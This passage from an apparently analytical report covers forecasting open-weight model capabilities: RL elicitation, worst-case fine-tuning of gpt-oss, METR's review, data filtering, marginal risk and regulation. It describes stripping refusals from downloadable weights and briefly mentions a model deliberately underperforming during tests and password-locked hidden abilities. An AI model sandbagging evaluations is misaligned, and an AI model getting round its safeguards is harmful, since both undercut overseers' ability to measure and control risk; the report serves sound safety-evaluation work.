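The paper cites an experiment in which models learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other without having seen an example of this. In the paper's own experiments, on artificial tasks with three small models, some models that performed each step reliably still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples of combined steps solved this, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

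The evidence seems to suggest that short reinforcement learning runs mostly improve small models' reliability in mathematics, while longer training can probably add some new combinations of existing skills. None of these experiments used a model close to the size of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3, so they can't show how much of what those two gained from further training was already latent.

#### Random rewards

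*What Will Post-Training Fix?* notes that spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct, can improve Qwen2.5-Math. These rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something it could already do. The same rewards have failed to help some models from other families.

Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from better formatting. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* examined runs on Qwen2.5-Math and found larger gains on problems where the base model had often failed to finish with an answer in the required form. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mainly improved formatting. After a further 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient grading, which ignores the format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning. Testers can check for formatting gains by grading the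 base model leniently before they train it and by including a run with random rewards for comparison.

Much of the research in this dispute, including s1 and LIMO, relies on Qwen models. A forecaster studying a different model family should give these results less weight until someone has replicated them on that family.

### Forecasting from a base model's pass@k

If reinforcement learning mainly makes occasional successes reliable, then a base model's pass@k shows roughly which problems are within reach of post-training. It is only a rough guide because training can close very different shares of the gap between the base model's single-attempt score and its score with 256 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' results on the harder set of problems in the table above, 450 steps of training raised the single-attempt score from 10.2% to 28.3%, which closed 31% of the gap. On MATH-500, which is easier,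 the same training raised the single-attempt score from 34.5% to 76.3%, which closed 68% of the gap to the base model's 256-attempt score of 96.2%. Some of the gain on both tests probably came from learning the answer format, since the researchers gave the base model no examples of how to answer.

Using the base model's score with 256 attempts as the forecast would have overestimated the trained model's score by about 41 points on the harder set and 20 on MATH-500. A better forecast uses the share of the gap between the one-attempt and 256-attempt scores that earlier training closed on a similar model and test. For example, if a new base model solves 20% of problems with one attempt and 70% within 256, and earlier runs closed between 30% and 70% of the gap, the forecast after training is 35% to 55%. The trained model could score higher if the developer also uses distillation or trains for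 much longer.

A model's score after fine-tuning on examples can mislead, and pass@k, which measures success over many attempts, may still be a better predictor. In a study that *Primitives and Paths* cites, pass@k predicted the score after reinforcement learning considerably better.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* tested in October 2026 how well such measures predict the improvement on each problem. It covered 18 training runs on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, and used problems that the base model had solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts. Training runs by different groups largely improved performance on the same problems. A perfect predictor of what the runs have in common would have a correlation of about 0.9 with their average gain. The base model's success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other, while a larger model's success rate had correlations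 of 0.52 and 0.45.

These correlations are low partly because the chosen problems all had success rates between 0.4% and 10%, and a measure will nearly always look weaker over such a narrow range. But forecasters most need help with these problems, because a rare success might become routine or stay rare.

The final score was easier to predict than the gain from training. The best measures available before training accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable differences in final accuracy between problems, but only 30% and 24% of those in the gain. The base model's ability carries over into the final score, so a measure can predict that score well without predicting much of the effect of training. The two base models also improved on largely different problems, with a correlation of 0.25 between their gains. The problems that one model improved on are therefore a poor guide to which ones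 another model will improve on, even if it is the same size.

Even a good forecast of the average run won't closely predict a single run. Only 28% to 36% of the variation between problems in one run's gains was common to all runs, so a perfect forecast of the common part would have a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.60 with any one run's gains ($\sqrt{0.28}$ and $\sqrt{0.36}$). Forecasting an average score over many problems should be easier, because some of the run-to-run differences on individual problems cancel out.

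### When fine-tuning finds nothing

A fine-tuning run that brings no improvement is only limited evidence that the model lacks the capability. The examples may be poor or unsuitable, as with the 100,000 that made Qwen worse. For some tasks, good examples may not exist, for instance if the model is better than any person who could write them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it fails if the model never succeeds by chance. It also needs a reliable way to check answers, which many real jobs don't have.

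A lack of money or skill can also limit what fine-tuning reveals. Repeating the s1 run takes only a few GPU-hours, but few outsiders have the hardware to fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3. Greenblatt and colleagues struggled with a standard algorithm, so a less experienced team could easily mistake its own error for a limit of the model. A model could even deliberately underperform during testing, which is one reason Greenblatt and colleagues studied hidden abilities.

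Testing separately the skills a task requires can help explain why a model fails it. If the model does every step well but never completes the task, training on a few examples of whole solutions might be enough, and it would be premature to call the ability absent. If it can't do some of the steps, it will probably need more substantial training. If it completes the task but fails the steps, *Primitives and Paths* recommends checking for leaked answers or for a solution that doesn't need those steps.

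Fine-tuning for one task can also make a model worse at others. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, fine-tuning on mathematics examples lowered the average score on six other benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Testers should therefore measure each ability on the version of the model that performs best at it, since users can download the original weights and train a separate copy for each task.

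A team can also test its own methods before trusting a negative result. It can train a copy of the model to show a known ability only when the prompt contains a password, then ask colleagues who don't have the password to recover the ability. If they can't, their failure to find other abilities is weak evidence that the model lacks them. Success shows only that they can find an ability that somebody trained into the model and then hid. An ability that nobody put there deliberately may be harder to find, because nobody knows what good performance would look like or which examples would bring it out.

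## Estimating the worst case before the weights are published

In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer fine-tunes a model before release the way a hostile user would, to find the most harm the weights could enable. Testing only the release version misses part of the risk, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and anyone who has the weights can undo that training.

### What refusals hide

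A released model's score on a dangerous task depends on willingness as well as ability. If the model refuses a fraction $r$ of the questions and answers the rest correctly with probability $q$, its score is

$$s=(1-r)\,q$$

If a model scores 30% and refuses half the questions, then $q$, the share it would answer correctly if it never refused, is 60%, provided that it refuses easy and hard questions equally often. If it refuses everything, the score is zero whatever $q$ is. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the release version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it always refused. After they removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

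Companies that host a model often add filters that block some requests and answers, but people who download the weights can run the model without them. Refusals are built into the weights, but Wallace and colleagues reduced the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% without harming the model's general abilities, and people had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

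Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities that refuses reliably may be safe to offer through a hosted service, where the company controls access, but not as downloadable weights. If a model has no dangerous abilities, its weights may be safe to publish even if it refuses unreliably. The result without safeguards therefore matters much more for an open-weight release. Bowen and colleagues still want companies to report the result with safeguards, because it shows whether the same safeguards could be trusted on a later, more dangerous hosted model.

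CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that refusals can affect results more in some subjects than in others. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models but left every model's trained refusals in place, and it tested no version with refusals removed. The refusals probably made little difference to the cyber scores, since GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks, although it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. In biology, CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models and fewer than other Chinese ones. These results don't measure how much a version without refusals would help someone, and CAISI describes them as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

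### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did their study before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this adversary with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

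They trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold there and had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks. They wanted to see whether either version would reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

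The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. It also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 80% | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
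| ProtocolQA (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-answer questions on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished laboratory protocols) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The one-point lead over o3 means little, since some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide. On four further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve the results.

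Fine-tuning improved the model's cybersecurity performance much less. The team trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level ones for testing. Its score on these rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other methods, including extra examples from a stronger model, added at most four percentage points.

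The team gives two main reasons for this. The original model had never refused these cyber tasks, so refusals were not lowering its score, and web access rarely helped. Most failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for general work as an agent, so a short period of cybersecurity training was unlikely to fix these problems.

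Repeated attempts could still raise the score. The team fitted this curve to its results:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and an $\alpha$ below 1 reflects that attempts tend to fail in the same way. The fit implies that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If $p$ were 20% (an invented value), $\alpha$ would be about 0.31, and those 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about six independent ones. The team thinks so many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system.

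Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models but doesn't substantially advance them. Their comparison probably overstates the addition, because they didn't fine-tune the other open models. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

### METR's review of the method

METR reviewed the plan before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI supplied an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. METR could recommend better elicitation or additional tests, but only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure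 agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage about differences between the draft and the published paper, but METR says its conclusions didn't change.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI then replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had made models look too capable, and reran all the models on the corrected test. It also added training data that resembled the test, published results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed, and explained what resources it assumed the adversary would have. METR counts 8 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while OpenAI counts 9. METR's count includes five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on further tests, so the review probably did more to strengthen the fine-tuning than to widen the range of abilities tested.

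METR's main remaining doubt was about the threshold for High. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. This matters because o3 was already close to the threshold, having beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests but ProtocolQA. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests and about the same on SecureBio's. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a further improvement of five points in biology would cross the threshold.

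### Could someone else do better?

A worst-case test can raise the lower bound on $C(m,b)$, the most anyone can get from the model within a budget. A forecaster who treats the result as an upper bound is assuming that nobody else will do better. That was a fairly safe assumption about most attackers in the weeks after the gpt-oss release, since few could match OpenAI's staff, software and computing power. It becomes less safe as more people work on the weights.

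A developer's team can outscore almost every outside team and still be beaten by one of them. Suppose outside teams' best scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the developer's team scores 8 points above their average. About 2% of outside teams would beat that score. With ten independent teams, the chance that at least one beats the developer is 21%. With 100, it is 90%. Real teams copy each other's methods, so their results aren't independent, and few can afford to fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3.

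Outsiders also have advantages that a developer lacks before release. They have years to work on the weights, while OpenAI had to fit its tests into a release schedule. They can use methods invented after the release. Some also have private data. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also used simple harnesses, although earlier research had found that more elaborate ones could help.

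OpenAI's study may also assume too limited an adversary. METR notes that the review did not cover someone with more money, such as a biology start-up, retraining the model extensively and publishing the result. Even if the start-up meant no harm, its weights could give attackers a better starting point. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai similarly points out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

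With further training, Kimi K3 became K3.1 Pro and gained 48 points on Moonshot's internal security test, whereas OpenAI's cyber training barely helped gpt-oss. The tests and models differ, and Moonshot may have spent far more than the adversary OpenAI imagined. But the contrast fits OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss failed mostly for reasons not specific to hacking. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro was trained with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. If broad training fixes the habits that make a model fail at long tasks, an estimate based on fine-tuning it only on hacking challenges could be far too low.

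Even if nobody publishes a better result with gpt-oss than OpenAI's, that will be weak evidence that OpenAI found the most the model can do. Stronger open models have appeared since August 2025, so outsiders have had little reason to try to get more out of gpt-oss. After a few months, these models also made the accuracy of OpenAI's estimate less important for public safety, because an attacker could start from a better model.

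### Marginal risk

Developers often justify a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it would add to what people can already do with existing tools. For capability alone, this can be written as

$$\Delta=C(m,b)-\max_{a\in A}C(a,b)$$

where $A$ is the set of models already available. If $\Delta$ is zero or negative, keeping the new weights private denies an attacker little and loses the benefits of openness. The framework accordingly recommends the most thorough testing for models that would exceed the closed frontier and lighter testing for those well below it. A fair comparison requires equal effort on both sides. OpenAI's study overstated $\Delta$ by fine-tuning only gpt-oss. A developer that tested its own model carelessly and used other companies' best published scores would understate it.

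The answer also depends on which models count as available. The Indian Express quotes Moonshot as aiming "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that aim according to Moonshot's published figures, which appear in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, while the closed GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.0%. But GLM-5.3, the other open-weight model with a score on this test, reached only 54.4%.

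The comparison with open models is usually more relevant to what an attacker can do, because closed models are often tested without the safeguards that block attackers' requests in the public versions. Some people get around those safeguards, so the right baseline lies somewhere between the best open model and the best closed one.

A more basic weakness is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even the next level, Critical, although none of them adds much alone. The ExploitBench scores show how fast such steps can add up:

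| Open-weight model | ExploitBench score | Increase over the previous row | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | – | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 8 points | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 22 points | Moonshot's table |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 20 points | Moonshot's table |

A rule that allowed any release within 25 points of the best open model would have permitted every step, for a total rise of about 51 points between June and November 2026. The exact total is uncertain because the scores come from different testers, but the problem doesn't depend on it. A limit of 5 points per release would still allow the same total rise, only more slowly.

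Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk, or how much harm the model could do regardless of what else is available. The framework suggests that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. A developer could also compare each new model with the best open model from a fixed date, such as a year earlier, so that its own recent releases can't be used to justify the next one.

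### Removing dangerous data

Developers can also try to limit the worst case by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is nothing hidden to recover. Another approach, "unlearning", trains a finished model to forget something. According to the framework, unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have undone the best methods with very little further training.

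In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had withstood. Filtering caused no measurable loss on unrelated tasks.

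The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, but they could still understand and use it when someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. A forecast for a filtered model should therefore include a test in which the model has documents or a search tool, because attackers will have them too. Experiments at this size also can't rule out that much larger models might work out more of the missing knowledge from the rest of their training data.

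Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data may not weaken the model in biology. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without the halving. After removing both models' refusals, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text. That seems reasonable for ordinary biology, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out. The team accepts elsewhere in the paper that restoring them might help an attacker.

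#### Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a similar approach to cybersecurity with K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified either score.

The measures cut 9.5 percentage points, or about a sixth, from a possible 57-point gain over K3's 33.3%. However, percentage points understate the effect near the top of a scale. Training multiplied K3's odds of success by about 19 without the measures and about 8.5 with them. The measures therefore roughly halved the final odds, but K3.1 Pro was still far better at these tasks than K3.

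The effect of the filtering may also be easy to reverse. Moonshot filtered the mid-training data and reinforcement learning tasks, but K3.1 Pro started from the already pretrained K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtering began in pretraining. Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how quickly a user with security data could bring K3.1 Pro back to 90.5%. A cautious forecaster should assume that well-funded users can do so, and should not treat 90.5% as a ceiling, since Moonshot wasn't trying to train the most dangerous model it could.

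### What developers publish

Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025. OpenAI had published results with and without safeguards for its closed model o1. Anthropic had tested only versions with few refusals, while Google had reported results only for versions with safeguards. The open-weight developers, whose safeguards were the easiest to remove, disclosed the least. Meta publicly described its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, reporting that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious actors but not whether the tested model could refuse. Meta had also tested a version for cyber risks "without guardrails", but it still refused some requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for V3, and Alibaba published only a brief test of whether its Qwen model complied with harmful requests.

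Practice in 2026 was sometimes more cautious but still fell short of OpenAI's study. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no cyber or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model because of cybersecurity risks. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. It is unclear whether those evaluations included fine-tuning. Moonshot's two scores for K3.1 Pro show the effect of its data removal, but they aren't a worst-case test because neither version was fine-tuned to do as much harm as possible.

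The framework that Z.ai helped write, published in November 2026, sets a higher standard. It calls capability tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release, and recommends repeating them after any major change to a model's training data, post-training, architecture or tools. By that standard, Moonshot should have run these tests on K3.1 Pro even if it had done them for K3.

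### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt it. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Bowen and colleagues note that its second draft called for a comparison of risk with and without safeguards. Under the final version, from July 2025, developers should elicit a model's capabilities as well as likely misusers could, for example by fine-tuning it. That comes close to requiring a worst-case test, but Meta declined to sign the code.

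California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release such a model, but they can choose their own tests. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed broader duties.

These thresholds could exclude some leading open models. Epoch AI's estimate of $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations for Kimi K2.5 is below both. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, it would have passed the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training and the Californian one after about 160 trillion. Z.ai's low revenue, which CAISI estimates at $105 million for 2025, would probably be enough on its own to exempt it from California's stricter duties.

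## Turning the evidence into a forecast and scoring it

Lags, scaling laws, elicitation experiments and worst-case tests each describe only part of a model's eventual score. A forecaster has to put these parts on one scale, add an allowance for what people will do with the weights after release, and state how uncertain the total is. The allowance is the hardest to estimate because it has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

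### Measuring later improvements in training compute

A better prompt might add 10 points on a mathematics test and a better harness 10 points on a coding test, but the two gains need not be equally impressive. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

$$\mathrm{CEG}=\frac{F'}{F}$$

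Here $F$ is the model's training compute, and $F'$ is the training compute that the same kind of model would need to reach the enhanced score without the enhancement.

One example concerns a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many answers to a mathematics problem. Training the verifier on feedback about each step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. With a verifier trained only on final answers, a model with 200 times more pretraining compute scored 20 points higher (72% instead of 52%). If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of $200^{8/20}$, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is about 8. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. A true gain of 6 points would give a CEG of about 5, and 10 points would give about 14.

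Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. Most of these figures are lower bounds, from cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it.

| Enhancement | Test | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Several reasoning benchmarks | More than 9 | None | 10 times higher |
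| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | School mathematics | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Short programming tasks | More than 10 | None | 80 times higher |

Most of the enhancements they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. AISI has more recently stated that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more compute, which is in the same range. But a large CEG on one test is weak evidence of a large CEG on others. The model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, yet it did not improve significantly at translation.

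A large CEG can also mean that extra compute hardly helps. The straight-line method gave a CEG of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark for a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and used a majority vote over its answers. Davidson and colleagues consider that figure implausible. The CEG is meaningless for many agent harnesses, because a bare model can't run programs or browse the web no matter how much compute was used to train it.

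### Why separate gains don't multiply

Multiplying the CEGs of two enhancements gives their combined CEG only if each helps just as much when the other is already in place. Often they fix the same failures, so enhancements with CEGs of 10 and 5 will often have a combined CEG below 50.

Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 tasks because it writes malformed tool commands, and that each tenfold increase in training compute would add 10 points. A new harness that repairs the commands would add 20 points on its own, so its CEG is 100. A short fine-tuning run that teaches the right format would also add 20 points on its own, for the same CEG. Multiplying the two CEGs gives 10,000, which corresponds to 40 points, but using both adds only 20 because they fix the same failures.

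The coding system AlphaCode is a smaller example. Its developers added six improvements one after another to a one-billion-parameter model. The solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but it fell slightly after three of the six steps, including the last. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns in general, but they found too few studies reporting both separate and combined gains to measure them. Gains can also reinforce each other. Taking a majority vote over a model's answers is useless if the model is never right, so fine-tuning may make voting worthwhile by making some answers correct. It is therefore safest to test the improvements together.

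### How much a second team can add

A forecaster also needs to know who has already worked on the model. In 2024, METR compared the effect of OpenAI's post-training on GPT-4 with what METR's staff could add afterwards. The test had 195 tasks from 12 groups, including repairing a server, writing a simple web service and answering hard questions using the web.

With a basic harness, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30%. METR then improved the harness over several rounds, adding tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. In the most complex version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR gives each score a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent,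 the true gain from the improved harness could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

This is some evidence for making a small allowance once a competent developer has finished post-training, and a very large one if the developer publishes only a base model. METR lists reasons the comparison could mislead in either direction. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% was probably too low a starting point. However, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning. People who have the weights can use both.

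The study is also old. METR's agents stopped improving before 500,000 tokens, whereas the models AISI tested in 2026 were often still improving at 50 million. METR was also a small outside team. When Moonshot put much more computing power into post-training K3, a model it had already trained to work as an agent, the resulting model scored 11 points higher on a general index. A forecaster should make separate allowances for outsiders with modest budgets and for a company that can afford another large training run.

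### Building the distribution

The calculation can follow the order in which the evidence arrives. Let $X$ be the best score that anyone will get from the finished model within the budget by a certain date. It is the sum of the first three parts from the opening section:

$$X=B+G+I$$

Here $B$ is the score in a standard test at release, $G$ the elicitation gap and $I$ the improvement after release.

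The lag gives a first estimate of $B$, which tests of the model itself can correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag method gives 50 points with a standard deviation of 6, and tests of a late checkpoint give 56 with a standard deviation of 4. A standard way to combine them is to weight each by $1/\sigma^2$, which gives the lag a weight of 31%, the tests 69%, and a combined estimate of 54. If the two errors were independent, the standard deviation would fall to 3.3. They probably aren't, since both estimates may depend on the same public benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 4.0.

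Next come the two allowances. Say that earlier models suggest 5 points for the elicitation gap, with a standard deviation of 4, and 4 points for later methods, with a standard deviation of 5. The central forecast is then 63. The width depends heavily on whether the three parts tend to be wrong together:

| Correlation between each pair of parts | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance of passing 80 |
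|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 51 to 75 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10.6 | 46 to 80 | 5% |

Positive correlation is plausible because one cause can raise all three parts. If the test rewards long, careful work, a model trained for that will score well at release, gain more from a larger token budget, and gain again when somebody improves the training method. But the correlation between $B$ and $G$ can be negative, because a developer that has trained the model to do what once required a clever harness leaves less for users to improve. A forecaster who can't tell which effect is stronger should at least run the forecast with both a positive and a negative correlation and report how much the upper tail moves.

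Normal distributions are convenient here but not quite right. The true elicitation gap can't be negative, because a user can always go back to the ordinary setup, so $G$ and $I$ should have longer upper tails. In practice it is easier to draw thousands of random values for each part and add the parts together in each draw. The same simulation can include events that change the whole forecast. If there is a 15% chance that nobody publishes a better model by the deadline, 15% of the draws for "the best open model" should use the best one already available.

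The lag already reflects the post-training that open developers normally do, so adding a full CEG on top counts it twice. Suppose a forecaster estimates that post-training is equivalent to using five times more compute. If the compute used in frontier training runs doubles every nine months, a rate that Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, this gain equals 21 months of growth. Subtracting it from a four-month lag would put open models nearly a year and a half ahead of closed ones, which is absurd because closed developers have used the same methods. The allowance should cover only what open developers and users will do beyond their usual practice.

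### What a forecast has to specify

Nobody could have settled the forecast "The best open model will score 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November," because it doesn't say which version of the index to use. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* lists K3.1 Pro at 46 on version 5.0.1, but the same model scored 55 on version 4.3. The company revised the index several times in 2026, and scores fell each time although the models' weights stayed the same.

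| Model | Score on an earlier version | Score on a later version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 (April) | 44 (July) |
| Kimi K3 | 57 (July) | 44 (October) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 (October) | 46 (November) |

The forecaster has to name the version of the index and specify what happens if the company stops running it. The forecast also needs the harness, the budget, the date, and who may modify the model. A usable wording might be: "On 30 November 2026, the highest score on version 4.3 of the index, as measured by Artificial Analysis at each model's strongest setting, among models whose original weights anyone can download." A second forecast could cover modified weights by adding "including any version that outsiders have fine-tuned for less than $50,000, in any public harness, with at most 50 million tokens per task". The two forecasts might differ by ten points, and people who argue about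 whether a model is dangerous often have different conditions in mind.

A forecast also needs quantiles, because a single number doesn't show whether the forecaster is confident or guessing. A 90% quantile of 60 means the forecaster sees a 90% chance that the result will be 60 or below.

### A backtest from July 2026

Late July 2026 is a good starting point for testing these methods, because Moonshot had just published K3 and would publish K3.1 Pro 100 days later. The task is to forecast how good the best open-weight model would be on 30 November.

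The answer needs a scale that stayed fixed over the period, such as the Progress Index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On that scale, K3 matched GPT-5.5, which dates from 23 April. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, so it matched the frontier of 1 September. The best open model therefore advanced by 131 days between July and November. An advance of zero would have meant that no open model had improved on K3, and an advance of 221 days would have meant that open models had caught up with the closed frontier of 30 November.

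*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging all models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. The objection is serious for comparisons over many years but weaker for those over four months.

#### The forecasts

Repeating the last gain gives two very different answers, depending on which model came last. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level that closed models first passed with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. From there to K3's level is 156 days. But the best open model just before K3 was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which yaroslavvb matches with GPT-5.4, from 5 March. From there to K3's level is only 49 days. (Both starting points come from other indexes, so these figures are rough.)

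The lag method doesn't require that choice. If open models trail closed ones by four months, which is Epoch AI's average, the best open model on 30 November will match the closed frontier of 31 July, an advance of 99 days over K3. The six-month lag from Epoch's stricter rule gives a lower end of 38 days, and the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's record at the time, 2.2 months, gives an upper end of 154 days. The longest lag in that record, 9.8 months, was already impossible because K3's weights were public and K3 would be only 7.3 months behind by the deadline.

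The last method adds a margin for extra post-training. There was good reason to do this in July, because DeepSeek had shown with R1 how much a developer could add to a published base model within weeks. A one-month margin raises the median and the upper quantile by 30 days but leaves the lower quantile unchanged, because the extra training might not happen.

#### The scores

Pinball loss is a standard way to score quantiles. If the forecaster gives $q$ as the quantile for probability $\tau$ and the outcome is $y$, the loss is

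$$\ell_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

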